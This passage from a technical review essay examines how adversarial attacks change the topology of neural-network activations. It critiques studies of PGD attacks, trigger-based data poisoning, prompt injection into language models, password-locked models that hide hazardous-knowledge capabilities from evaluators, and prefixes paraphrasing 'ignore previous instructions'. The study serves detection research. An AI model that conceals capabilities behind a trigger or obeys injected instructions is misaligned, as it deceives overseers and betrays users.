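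Naitzat and colleagues also tested four real datasets, including MNIST. They reduced each digit image to 50 numbers and trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to tell one digit from the other nine. The table gives the sum β₀ + β₁ + β₂ for images of zeros, at the finest of three scales.

| Activation function | Input | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 356 | 145 | 30 | 9 |
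| leaky ReLU | 525 | 182 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 525 | 106 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of this drop probably comes from loops and cavities rather than clusters. At the coarsest scale, the sum for the input images was already 1, so there can be only one cluster. If the scales count links, as they do for the generated data, the number of clusters is the same at all three scales, because linked points are already connected at the finest. The 525 features would then be one cluster and 524 loops and cavities, and the network would have removed small holes from a class that was connected from the start.

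### Larger image classifiers

Naitzat and colleagues considered it largely infeasible to compute full barcodes for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, reduced the computation by sampling. A convolutional layer produces a vector of activations at each position in the image, and they used only the longest vector from each image for their barcodes.

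They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and measured the distances between the barcodes of different layers. The pattern of distances was nearly the same whether they compared layers within one network or across two, with a correlation of about 0.91. The shape of the activations thus seems to depend little on the training run. However, the measure failed a sensitivity test, in which they removed increasing amounts of a layer's variation and checked whether the distance reflected the loss. They also didn't report Betti numbers by layer, so the result doesn't confirm that classes lose their holes in larger networks.

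Their evidence about classes comes from a different tool, the mapper graph, which is built by sorting activation vectors by length into overlapping ranges and clustering the vectors within each range. Each cluster becomes a node, and two nodes are joined if they share a vector. In the last convolutional layer, the graph had a centre of short vectors from mixed classes. Branches of longer vectors ran outward from this centre, each dominated by one class. Earlier layers separated the classes less well. Graphs for ten ImageNet classes showed similar branches in the last layers of the image classifiers ResNet-18, AlexNet and two versions of Inception.

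Purvine and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images but did not attack the networks. The branches were stable under weak noise and became less distinct as the noise grew.

### Neural collapse

The activations of a class can become far more regular than a single cluster without holes. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continued training after they had stopped making errors on the training images. In the last layer before the output, the activations of each class moved closer and closer to their mean. The class means moved towards the corners of a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to any number of corners.

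Let μ_c be the mean activation vector of class c, measured from the mean of all classes, and let C be the number of classes. Under neural collapse, all the μ_c have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is

−1/(C − 1).

This puts the class means 120° apart for three classes, like the corners of an equilateral triangle seen from its centre, and 96.4° apart for ten. The output weights for each class also line up with that class's mean, so the network in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

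Under perfect collapse, the barcode of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would have 49,990 finite 0-bars of length zero, because the images of each class coincide. The other nine finite 0-bars would each be as long as an edge of the simplex. There would be no 1-bars, because all edges and triangles between the corners appear at the same scale.

Real networks approach this state to varying degrees. *MahaVar* (2026), a method for recognising out-of-distribution inputs, relies on earlier evidence that the pattern begins to form before training converges. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training doesn't enforce it in practice. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a ResNet-18 showed neural collapse on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on test images. Neural collapse therefore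 mainly describes how a network treats the images it was trained on.

### Three ways for clusters to change

Under attack, points can move into another cluster, clusters can spread, or clusters can merge. Each of these changes affects the barcode differently. Suppose classes A, B and C have 100 points each. The class centres are 10 apart, and every point lies within 0.5 of its centre. Two points of the same class are then at most 1 apart, and two points of different classes are at least 9 apart.

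| Change | Long 0-bars, all points | Short 0-bars, all points | Long 0-bars, class A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, at least 9 | 297, at most 1 | 0 |
| 30 points of A leap into B's cluster | 2, at least 9 | 297, at most 1 | 1 |
| All of A leaps to B, B to C and C to A | 2, at least 9 | 297, at most 1 | 0 |
| All clusters spread to a radius of 2 | 2, at least 6 | 297, at most 4 | 0 |
| The centres of A and B move to 1 apart | 1, at least 9 | 298, at most 2 | 0 |

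A leap can leave the homology of the whole set almost unchanged. In the third row, if each point lands exactly where another used to be, the cloud is the same set of points and has the same barcode, but a nearest-mean classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. This is consistent with the stability theorem, which allows points to move a long way without changing the barcode.

Naitzat and colleagues computed a separate barcode for each true class. This method detects the leap in the second row, because class A now has two clusters, but not the leap in the third row, where each class stays together in its new place. Detecting that one requires knowing which class each cluster originally belonged to.

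### Where attacked images land

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, measured what attacks do to collapsed clusters. They trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In the main experiments, they attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD, which changed no pixel by more than 8/255 of the brightness range and reduced accuracy to 0%.

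When the attacked images were grouped by their true class, they no longer formed tight clusters, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Random noise had almost no effect on either. Su and colleagues gave the noise a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel, and the attack changed each pixel by at most 8/255, so the attack was no larger than the noise in Euclidean distance. The loss of structure must therefore come from the direction of the change, not its size.

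When Su and colleagues grouped the same images by the class the network now predicted, most of the structure returned. The mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the predicted class. They call this "cluster leaping". They regard it as a real finding because the attack is designed only to push an image away from its true class, not toward the centre of another.

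However, the direction of a group mean is weak evidence for leaping by itself. Suppose every attacked image stops on the boundary, halfway between its own class's corner and the predicted class's corner. With ten classes, each image is then 48° from the predicted class's direction, so none has really joined the new cluster. But if the images predicted as one class come equally from the nine others, their sideways displacements cancel, and their mean points exactly towards the predicted class.

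A second experiment rules this out. Su and colleagues directed every image of class 1 towards class 2, every image of class 2 towards class 3, and so on in a circle. All the images in a predicted class then came from the same source class, so differences between sources could not cancel out in the mean. If the images had stopped halfway, the mean would have been 48° away from the target class. Instead, the means lined up with the target classes and had nearly equal angles between them, so on average the attacked images did reach the direction of another class.

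The attacked images did not reach the exact position of the target corner. Their group means differed in length, while the clean group means were equally long, and the images within each group remained somewhat scattered. The study's introduction places attacked images "almost exactly" at the target corner, but the measurements support this only for their direction.

The circular attack is close to the third row of the table. Su and colleagues didn't compute barcodes, but the geometry suggests that the number of long 0-bars would still be one less than the number of classes, provided the scatter within clusters stays smaller than the gaps between them. The long bars would no longer be equal, because the lengths of the class means differ, and the short bars would grow. The mean death of the 0-bars would therefore reflect the increased scatter but not the movement of inputs from one class's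 cluster to another's, which is what changes the predictions.

### Early and late layers

To find where in the network attacked images start to leave their classes, Su and colleagues assigned each image to the nearest clean class mean in each layer. In early layers, this method gave the correct class for about 40% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, while the network's own output was wrong for all the attacked training images. Attacked and clean images were also about equally clustered in early layers, and a difference appeared only in later ones.

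The result also held for test images. This matters for Gebhart and colleagues' claim that an attacked image keeps traces of its original class, because they trained their SVM on the clean originals. Su and colleagues calculated the class means without the clean originals of their test images, so prior exposure to those originals can't explain the 40%.

This doesn't show that early layers are robust in general. PGD targeted the final output, and an attack on the early-layer classifier could probably be more effective there. The early layers also had little clustering to lose, since even clean classes are loosely clustered there and tighten gradually with depth.

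In *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (2023), Lee and Vijayan reached a similar result with a different method. They trained a self-organizing map on the activations at each of four stages of a network. Each map is a 20-by-20 grid of units, where each unit stores a typical activation pattern and neighbouring units store similar patterns. The distance on the grid between the units that best match an image's clean and attacked versions measures how far the attack moves the image.

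PGD attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs, limited to 1/255 per pixel, reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 77.8% to 3.6% and that of ResNet-50 from 93.0% to 6.6%. On the maps, attacked images moved very little in the first stage and noticeably further in the fourth. Images with random noise added hardly moved in any stage, and the noise didn't change accuracy.

This noise was a weaker control than the one Su and colleagues used. Lee and Vijayan drew it uniformly from 0 to 1/255, so every pixel became slightly brighter. Its typical size was about 0.58/255, while PGD could change every pixel by the full 1/255 in either direction.

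On the maps, units matching clean images of the same class were spread out in early stages and close together in later ones. For attacked images, Lee and Vijayan report only the distance moved, which doesn't show whether an image that moved four units entered another class's region or ended up between classes.

They suspect that networks are vulnerable because early layers give all images very similar activation patterns, which a small change to the input could confuse. Their own measurements fit this poorly. If attacks worked this way, we would expect attacked images to move farther on the first map than they did. Each map spreads its units over the patterns that its stage produces, so a short move on the first map means that the image's pattern changed little relative to the differences between images.

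More recent studies also find that the effect of an attack grows with depth, though not always evenly. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measures how much each layer amplifies a disturbance. If z_k(x) is the activation in layer k for a clean image x, and x′ is an altered version, the amplification is

‖z_{k+1}(x′) − z_{k+1}(x)‖ / ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖.

Attacks were amplified beyond the usual level for harmless changes far more often than harmless changes were, mostly at a few transitions between layers. A disturbance that grows 64-fold over six layers could double at each layer, or grow eightfold at two layers and not at all at the other four. If the growth is concentrated in two layers, a cluster could look intact in one layer and lose many of its members in the next.

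*Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) compares a standard network with a more robust version. Attacks changed the standard network's activations more than the robust network's, and this gap widened in deeper layers. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) compares a classifier that works on the signal itself with one that works on the parameters of a small network fitted to the signal. PGD heavily deformed the well-separated classes in the signal classifier's activations but barely changed the parameter classifier's inputs. Both the larger activation changes and the deformation could be any of the three kinds of change.

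### Networks trained on attacked images

Papyan and colleagues originally expected neural collapse to help against attacks, since it puts the classes as far apart as possible. The leaps in ordinary networks show that this distance isn't enough. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how far it can move an image compared with the distance to the nearest boundary, and a network can amplify a small change in pixels enough to cross the whole gap.

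Adversarial training produced a different arrangement. Su and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, which they recomputed throughout training, until the networks classified both clean and attacked training images perfectly. The clean and attacked images then each formed a simplex, and the two simplexes coincided. The attacked images were more spread out around the corners, but they stayed with their own class.

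Su and colleagues also tested TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean images against consistency between clean and attacked ones. It produces robust networks, but their activations did not collapse into tight clusters for either clean or attacked images. The measured variation was about ten times that under adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex. Robustness therefore does not require tight, evenly spaced clusters, although *3D-ANC* (2025) trains for equally spaced class centres in the hope of making networks robust.

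The matching simplexes also didn't generalize to test images. There, class clusters collapsed even less in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, and attacked images no longer formed a simplex. Perfect accuracy on attacked training images had made the simplexes possible, and the networks were less accurate on attacked test images.

### Do clusters merge?

None of these experiments shows an attack merging two class clusters, but a barcode could easily give that impression. When Su and colleagues used untargeted PGD, the attacked images ended up in some wrong classes much more often than others. With many classes, as in CIFAR-100, some may receive no images. The cloud of attacked images then has fewer clusters and fewer long 0-bars than the clean cloud, just as it would if clusters had merged.

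Data poisoning is an extreme case, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that the network learns to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the image. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), CIFAR-10 images with the trigger landed in one compact region near the target class, whatever class they came from. These images alone would form one cluster, instead of the ten that clean images form. Unlike a small perturbation, this attack changes the network as well as the input.

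Comparing the attacked points with the clean class means in the same layer can distinguish a merger from a mass leap. The points lie near the mean of a single wrong class after a leap, but between two means if the clusters have merged halfway. This comparison requires the points' labels and positions, which a barcode does not contain.

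## How do adversarial prompts change the shape of activations in language models?

In a classifier, researchers can test whether an attack moves images from one class's cluster to another's. A language model that answers in free text has no fixed set of classes, so Fay and colleagues instead compare two collections of prompts, one clean and one carrying an attack, and measure how their activation clouds differ. They call the difference "topological compression". Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) use the same name in *The Shape of Vulnerability* for a change in the attention maps of much smaller models, although the loops they measured mostly changed in the opposite direction.

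### The prompt-injection experiment

Fay and colleagues took their prompts from TaskTracker, a dataset for studying indirect prompt injection. The users' requests include coding problems and questions, and the injected tasks come from safety benchmarks such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The six models are Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Mistral 7B, LLaMA3 8B, Phi3-medium (14 billion), Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA3 70B.

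The barcodes come from roughly the same five layers in every model: 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. In a model with 32 layers, these run from the first to the last. LLaMA3 70B has 80 layers, so its results cover less than the first half of the model.

For each layer, the 128 clouds of 4,096 prompts contain more than 520,000 draws from about 62,000 examples, so the average example appears in about eight clouds. Clouds of the same kind are similar partly because they share prompts, so their similarity doesn't show how much the barcode would vary with new requests or new attacks.

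Forty-one numbers summarise a barcode. Thirty-five of them are the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and three quartiles of each of five quantities: the deaths of the 0-bars (clusters), and the births, deaths, persistence and birth-to-death ratios of the 1-bars (loops). The other six are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, computed separately for clusters and loops.

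Many of these numbers are correlated. Fay and colleagues dropped any number whose correlation with one they had already kept exceeded 0.5. For Mistral 7B, this left nine numbers in layer 8 and four in layer 24. One of the four in layer 24 is the count of 0-bars, which should be the same for every cloud of 4,096 points, so the barcode there gives about three separate measurements.

### Wider gaps and fewer loops

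In all six models, the 0-bars of poisoned clouds die later on average than those of clean clouds, which means neighbouring prompts lie farther apart. Poisoned clouds also usually have fewer loops, and these loops appear at larger scales and last longer. Fay and colleagues use "compression" to mean that a few large features replace many small ones.

The table gives the differences between poisoned and clean clouds for the loops in Mistral 7B. A positive number means the value is higher under attack.

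| Layer | Mean birth | Mean persistence | Number of loops | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0004 | 0.0000 | −3.8 | −0.02 |
| 8 | +0.0293 | +0.0002 | −118.9 | −0.15 |
| 16 | +0.2375 | +0.0047 | −154.8 | −0.19 |
| 24 | +0.5694 | +0.0120 | −154.0 | −0.21 |
| 32 | +14.7376 | +0.3182 | −166.4 | −0.22 |

The pattern is clear from layer 8 onwards. In layer 1, the poisoned clouds have only about four fewer loops, and their loops appear slightly earlier instead of later. Phi3-mini gives nearly the same result in layer 1, but in LLaMA3 8B the poisoned clouds already have 87 fewer loops at that layer.

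Three models depart from the pattern of fewer, longer-lived loops under attack. In layer 32, Phi3-mini has 136 more loops under attack, and Mixtral's loops are shorter-lived. In LLaMA3 70B, the number of loops rises in some layers and falls in others, with no overall trend.

The exceptions in the loop count matter most, because uniformly enlarging the cloud, as in the doubled square, can produce every part of the pattern except the count. The increase in persistence is also small compared with the shift in scale. In layer 32 of Mistral 7B, the average loop appears 14.74 later and disappears 15.06 later, so it lasts only 0.32 longer.

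Fay and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign that loop lifetimes are less even under attack. But entropy also falls when there are fewer loops. A drop from 830 loops to 664, for example, would lower the entropy by log(830/664), or about 0.22, even if the lifetimes stayed just as even. That would account for the entire entropy drop in layer 32 of Mistral 7B. The paper lists differences for five layers in each of three models, and in all fifteen cases the entropy and the number of loops change in the same direction. This includes the last layer of Phi3-mini, where both rise.

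A logistic regression, which weights the summary numbers and adds them up, separated clean clouds from poisoned ones without error in every layer tested and in all six models. For Mistral 7B, the mean death of the 0-bars, which is the average gap between neighbours, was most closely linked to the difference in every layer. The number of loops also contributed. Fay and colleagues caution that this ranking doesn't make the loops unimportant, since the statistics for clusters and loops are strongly correlated.

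Clouds of activations can be perfectly separable even when an attack shifts them only slightly, because each cloud combines many prompts. If an attack shifts some quantity by a tenth of its standard deviation across prompts, the shift is almost undetectable in a single prompt, but the average over 4,096 independent prompts moves by 6.4 standard errors. In the later layers of Mistral 7B, clouds of just 100 prompts were enough for perfect classification, so the shift there must be larger. Recognising a single poisoned prompt is a different task, for which simpler linear probes are also available.

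### Password-locked models

The second attack changes the model instead of the prompt. A password-locked model answers badly unless the prompt contains a password, so its developer can hide a capability from evaluators. Fay and colleagues password-locked Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B by fine-tuning them, using 3,347 synthetic questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They first removed questions that the original models couldn't answer. Each remaining question appeared twice in training, once with the password and a correct answer, and once with no password and a wrong answer.

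They then recorded last-token activations for held-out questions with the password (the "elicited" state) and without it (the "locked" state). They treat the locked state as the adversarial one, although its prompt is just the question. The extra text is therefore in the non-adversarial prompt, the reverse of prompt injection. The question set has fewer than 4,096 questions, so these point clouds presumably had fewer than 4,096 points or contained repeated prompts.

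The next table subtracts the elicited values from the locked ones, so a positive number again means a higher value in the adversarial condition.

| Layer | Mistral 7B: mean birth | Mean persistence | Number of loops | LLaMA3 8B: mean birth | Mean persistence | Number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.005 | +0.0002 | −27.2 | +0.013 | +0.0005 | −3.2 |
| 8 | +0.193 | +0.0064 | −14.1 | +0.343 | +0.0130 | −27.9 |
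| 16 | −0.039 | +0.0041 | −10.9 | +0.048 | −0.0021 | −135.3 |
| 24 | −0.672 | −0.0315 | +0.2 | +0.117 | +0.0037 | −61.9 |
| 32 | −14.645 | −0.6503 | −9.3 | +0.975 | +0.0707 | −28.3 |

In LLaMA3 8B, loops mostly follow the prompt-injection pattern. In the locked state, they are fewer and appear later in all five layers, and they are longer-lived in four. Mistral 7B follows this pattern only in layers 1 and 8. From layer 16 onwards, its loops appear earlier in the locked state, and in layers 24 and 32 they are also shorter-lived. In layer 32, the average birth is 14.6 lower in the locked state, while prompt injection raises it by 14.7.

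The pattern in Mistral 7B's 0-bars also reverses. From layer 8 onwards, a low mean death predicts the locked state in the logistic regression, whereas under prompt injection a high mean death indicates the attack. The evidence for LLaMA3 8B is unclear. A plot caption describes the same reversed direction for layers 8, 16 and 32, but the model in the caption is Mistral, and according to the accompanying text, the clear division disappears in later layers.

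Fay and colleagues report these sign changes in their appendix, but claim in their abstract that "a consistent topological signature persists throughout" both attacks. Their measurements support the weaker claim that a classifier trained on either attack can separate that attack's two conditions. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, a detector trained on prompt injection to look for wide gaps and late loops would tend to mistake the locked state for the clean one.

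### Executed, refused and ignored injections

A model given a poisoned prompt may carry out the injected task, in which case the attack succeeds, or it may refuse or ignore the task. Fay and colleagues separated these outcomes in an analysis of how activations spread out locally. Of their analyses, this one links geometry to behaviour most directly.

They represented each input by a difference vector, the last token's activation minus its activation in a baseline pass. For each vector, they took the 30 nearest neighbours in the same layer and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. If the variances along these directions are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on, the local dispersion ratio is

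(λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁.

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 0.25 because the points lie roughly along a line. Variances of 4, 4 and 4 give a ratio of 2. Scaling up the whole neighbourhood leaves the ratio unchanged. The calculation doesn't use persistent homology.

In layers 1 to 8, clean inputs generally had a higher ratio than injected ones. Around layer 16, the ratio for executed and ignored injections often rose above the clean level, while the ratio for refused injections typically fell below it. LLaMA3 8B showed this split clearly, although the ratio for its refused injections first rose briefly.

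Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses extra capacity to interpret the injected request, and that a refusal cuts this short. But the ratio was high for injections the model ignored as well as for those it executed, which fits this explanation poorly. The ratio therefore distinguishes refusals from other responses but gives little indication of whether an attack succeeded. Refusals may be compact simply because models phrase them in similar ways, which would make the activations just before them similar too.

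Fay and colleagues chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned inputs, which probably exaggerates the difference. As a control, they also split a mixed pool of clean and poisoned inputs at random into two balanced groups. The groups should have had the same average ratio, but they differed systematically. Fay and colleagues count this as support for their result, although it suggests that something was wrong with the split.

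A related test compared the directions of the difference vectors using cosine distance, which ignores length. In deeper layers, poisoned vectors typically pointed in more varied directions than clean ones. This suggests that greater length alone doesn't explain the wider spread, although the difference vectors are measured from a baseline and so form a different cloud from the raw activations used to compute the barcodes. LLaMA3 70B was again an exception, with less varied directions under attack in its middle layers.

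### Neurons in neighbouring layers

In the neuron-level analysis, Fay and colleagues computed a separate barcode for each prompt. Each point is a neuron, plotted by its activations in two layers. When the layers are neighbours, most points lie near the diagonal because the two activations are similar. Neurons whose activations change a lot lie away from it, where they can form loops. They analysed 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts in each of three models (Mistral 7B, Phi3-mini and LLaMA3 8B), using the total length of the 1-bars as a measure of complexity.

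They also analysed activations normalised to mean 0 and variance 1, to remove differences in scale. As a further control, they shuffled the neuron indices so that each point paired the activations of two unrelated neurons.

Shuffling one layer's activations can create a loop by changing only how the values are paired across layers. Suppose four neurons have activations of −1, −1, 1 and 1 in one layer and the same in the next. Two points then lie at (−1, −1) and two at (1, 1), so there is no loop. Reordering the second layer's values as −1, 1, 1 and −1 moves the points to the corners of a square with sides of length 2, which has a loop that appears at distance 2 and disappears at about 2.83.

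In Mistral 7B, the difference between clean and poisoned prompts disappeared after shuffling, so it depends on how the values are paired and not just on their range within each layer. The plot only compares same-numbered neurons and doesn't trace the learned connections between layers, so it doesn't establish Fay and colleagues' conclusion that the effect relies on specific neuron-to-neuron pathways. The control also can't show whether the attack or some other difference between the two sets of texts changed the pairing.

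In the early layers of Mistral 7B, clean prompts had a greater total loop length than poisoned prompts, but this order reversed around layer 12. In LLaMA3 8B it reversed around layer 15 or later, and in Phi3-mini clean prompts had the greater length throughout. A gradual trend can produce such a reversal, which only marks the layer where the two averages are equal, so the reversal alone doesn't establish the phase transition that Fay and colleagues describe.

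They also present the neuron plots and the prompt clouds as converging evidence of compression. But in the deeper layers of Mistral 7B and LLaMA3 8B, poisoned prompts have more total loop length in the neuron plots and fewer loops in the prompt clouds. These results are compatible because the first describes loops among neurons and the second describes loops among prompts. Both show that clean and poisoned inputs differ, but only the prompt clouds become simpler in these layers.

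The effect weakened when the two layers were farther apart. The ratio between clean and poisoned values remained distinct from the shuffled control when the layers were one or three apart, but overlapped considerably with it when they were ten apart.

Fay and colleagues propose finding informative layers without knowing which prompts are poisoned, by looking for where a barcode statistic varies most across all prompts. For total loop length in Mistral 7B, four of the five highest peaks in variance matched the five largest differences between clean and poisoned prompts. Some of this agreement is automatic, because in a pool that is half clean and half poisoned, a difference of d between the group means adds d²/4 to the overall variance. If only 1% of prompts were poisoned, it would add about 0.01d², roughly 25 times less, and the peaks would be harder to find.

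### Attention maps in small models

Tsai and colleagues presented their study at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2026 Student Research Workshop. They examined BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ELECTRA-small, CodeBERT and DistilGPT2, mostly in layer 6. RoBERTa and CodeBERT have about 125 million parameters each, roughly a thirtieth the size of Phi3-mini, the smallest model in the other study.

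They added one of two kinds of prefix to ordinary texts. "Sandbagging" prefixes, which resemble compliance warnings, went before Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Other researchers also use "sandbagging" for password-locking, which has little in common with these prefixes. "Code injection" prefixes, such as an order to ignore previous instructions and execute something, went before short programming problems. There were 50 pairs of texts with and without a prefix for sandbagging, though some analyses used only 20, and 20 pairs for code injection.

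For each text, Tsai and colleagues averaged the attention maps of all heads in a layer and rescaled the weights to run from 0 to 1. They then averaged the two weights between each pair of tokens to get a single value, S, and defined the distance between the tokens as 1 − S, so strongly connected tokens join first.

The study measures how attention changes when a certain kind of sentence precedes a text, not whether any attack worked. It labels its table of model outputs "illustrative (not actual)". Five of the six models are encoders, which turn a text into internal representations and don't normally write replies, so they can't refuse a request or deliberately answer badly. The added sentence also makes the text longer, which could change the barcode by itself.

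In the sample plots for BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilGPT2, loops appeared at smaller scales and persisted over a shorter range of scales when the prompt had a sandbagging prefix. The Betti-1 curve, which gives the number of loops present at each scale, peaked at a scale of about 0.011 with the prefix and 0.013 without it, and the peak was higher with the prefix. Tsai and colleagues define topological compression as a reduction in complexity, but they describe the higher peak as an increase in complexity.

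The scales in these plots don't seem to match the stated distance. If distance is 1 − S, a loop born at 0.01 requires a ring of tokens in which every neighbouring pair has an attention value of at least 0.99. Such rings should be rare, because few pairs come close to the maximum weight. The scales would fit raw attention weights much better, since these average 0.01 in a text of 100 tokens. If the calculation used raw weights as distances, it joined the most weakly connected tokens first, which would change what "earlier" loops mean.

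Code injection gave a less uniform result. Tsai and colleagues report that loops in CodeBERT clustered more tightly with the injection prefix but did not necessarily become very short-lived. In the same discussion, they also describe these loops as spanning nearly the entire plot, which contradicts the tighter clustering.

They also measured the bottleneck distance between barcodes with and without the prefix. With code injection, the mean distance was almost twice as large for CodeBERT as for BERT (0.0092 against 0.0048). They infer that CodeBERT is especially vulnerable to attacks through code. But a larger change in attention isn't evidence of greater vulnerability without a measurement of how often the attacks succeed. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the distance between two ordinary texts, or between a text with and without a harmless prefix.

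### Two meanings of topological compression

Tsai and colleagues cite Fay and colleagues' description of compression and consider their own findings consistent with it. The table compares what each study measured.

| | Fay and colleagues (prompt injection) | Tsai and colleagues (sandbagging prefixes) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Last-token activations from many prompts | Attention map of one text |
| Each point | A prompt | A token |
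| 0-bars | Die later | Not a criterion |
| Birth of loops | Later | Earlier |
| Persistence of loops | Usually longer | Shorter |
| Number of loops | Usually fewer in total | More present at the peak |
| Spread of births and deaths | Not a criterion | Tighter clustering |

The two studies report opposite changes in the birth and persistence of loops. Their loop counts also seem to conflict, but they aren't directly comparable because one study counts all loops and the other counts only those present at a single scale.

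The two results can both be true, because an attack could spread prompts farther apart in activation space while also creating many brief loops among the tokens of each prompt. But the attention study can't count as a replication of the activation study. If both longer-lived and shorter-lived loops qualify as compression, almost any change in persistence would confirm the theory. A claim about compression is testable only if it specifies what is measured and whether each statistic should rise or fall.

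### Older models and newer studies

Both studies used only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose activations anyone can inspect. Fay and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and Tsai and colleagues used models from 2018 to 2020. These models are all well behind the current frontier. No one appears to have tested for topological compression in the strongest current models, whose developers generally don't give outside researchers access to activations.

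Later work has reused the method or the term more than it has tested the finding. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows barcodes through training. At each checkpoint, it uses the last-token activations of 250 prompts per condition in five layers and measures how often the model refuses requests. Its 41-number summary follows the approach of Fay and colleagues, but it has 19 numbers for clusters, 21 for loops and one ratio between the two counts, while the original has 10 for clusters and 31 for loops. The two summaries can therefore be compared only statistic by statistic. *Topological Attribution Distance (TAD)* (2026), a study of how retrieved text influences a model's analysis of incident logs, cites compression across six models as an earlier finding.

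Studies that don't use topology also find internal changes under attack. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) compares ordinary prompts with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. It finds differences in attention and, in certain layers, in the size of the activations. A difference in size can by itself change the length of bars.

*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) investigates which internal changes cause a model to obey an injected instruction. In models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the influence on compliance was concentrated in a few linear directions in the final third of the layers. Stealthy attacks took different routes through the early layers but converged on the same late ones. Fay and colleagues could separate clean from poisoned clouds as early as layer 1. Given these results, much of the early difference between the clouds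 may have little to do with whether the model obeys.

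## Are the reported changes specific to attacks?

Attacked inputs usually differ from clean ones in ways other than the attack itself. They may produce larger activations or be unlike the training data, and text inputs may also be longer or come from a different source. Any of these differences could change a barcode, so each needs its own control.

### Larger activations

The mean 0-bar death, the statistic most closely linked to prompt injection in Mistral 7B, is an average distance between neighbouring activations, so if every activation is scaled up, it grows by the same factor. Fay and colleagues computed their barcodes from Euclidean distances between the activations for different prompts, and they don't mention rescaling the activations first.

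Their published differences allow a rough check. Suppose an attack multiplied every activation by a factor s greater than 1. If clean loops have a mean birth of b and a mean death of d, these would rise by (s − 1)b and (s − 1)d. Dividing one rise by the other gives

(s − 1)d / (s − 1)b = d / b,

which is the ratio that clean loops had to begin with. In layer 32 of Mistral 7B, the rises are 15.06 and 14.74, so their ratio is 1.022. Layers 16 and 24 give 1.019 and 1.021. Scaling would therefore explain both rises if the mean death of clean loops is about 2% above their mean birth.

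That is plausible, because loops in such clouds tend to die soon after they are born. In a separate experiment on layer 16 of the same model, Fay and colleagues report a median birth of 69.36 and a median death of 71.59 for clean prompts, a death-to-birth ratio of 1.032. The clean averages from the main experiment would show whether the explanation is right. But scaling can't explain the fall in the number of loops.

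Seven of the 41 summary numbers describe the ratio of birth to death, which uniform scaling doesn't affect. For layers 8, 16 and 32 of Mistral 7B, the classifier's inputs included the mean ratio. But Fay and colleagues don't say whether the mean ratio rises or falls under attack, or how well a classifier would do with only the ratios and the loop count.

In the neuron plots, clean and poisoned prompts still differed after normalisation to control for scale. But each plot describes the neurons within one prompt, so the plots can't show whether the gaps between prompts also remain after rescaling.

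The cosine distances come closer. For two vectors a and b of length 1, separated by an angle θ,

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos θ),

so comparing cosine distances amounts to giving every vector the same length first. Poisoned prompts typically pointed in more varied directions in deeper layers, which is the best evidence that more than length changes. But Fay and colleagues averaged the distance over all pairs of prompts, while 0-bars depend on a few short distances. If two tight clusters move apart, the average over all pairs rises a lot, while nearly all the 0-bars keep their length. Barcodes computed from the cosine distances would close this gap.

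### Different source texts

The clean and poisoned prompts also contain different documents. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) describes TaskTracker, whose test set has 31,134 clean and 31,134 poisoned examples, matching the total of more than 62,000 used for the barcodes. The clean documents come from HotPotQA, a question-answering dataset whose examples typically contain several paragraphs. According to the paper's appendix, most injected tasks went into single paragraphs from another dataset, SQuAD, and only the long jailbreaks went into HotPotQA texts. But an overview table also lists the other injected tasks under HotPotQA, so the exact mix is unclear.

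This design made sense for its original purpose. Abdelnabi and colleagues had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to activations, on SQuAD texts, and the poisoned ones were longer because they contained an extra task. They then tested the probe on long clean texts from HotPotQA, which showed that it hadn't merely learned to treat long texts as poisoned.

The barcode classifier lacks this protection because Fay and colleagues trained and tested it on clouds drawn from the same test set, so it could rely on any difference between HotPotQA and SQuAD. TaskTracker's validation data include 17,198 clean examples drawn from both sources. Comparing the clean HotPotQA and SQuAD clouds would show how much the source matters. The poisoned validation examples all use SQuAD paragraphs, so one could also compare them with clean SQuAD prompts to hold the source constant.

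### Added text

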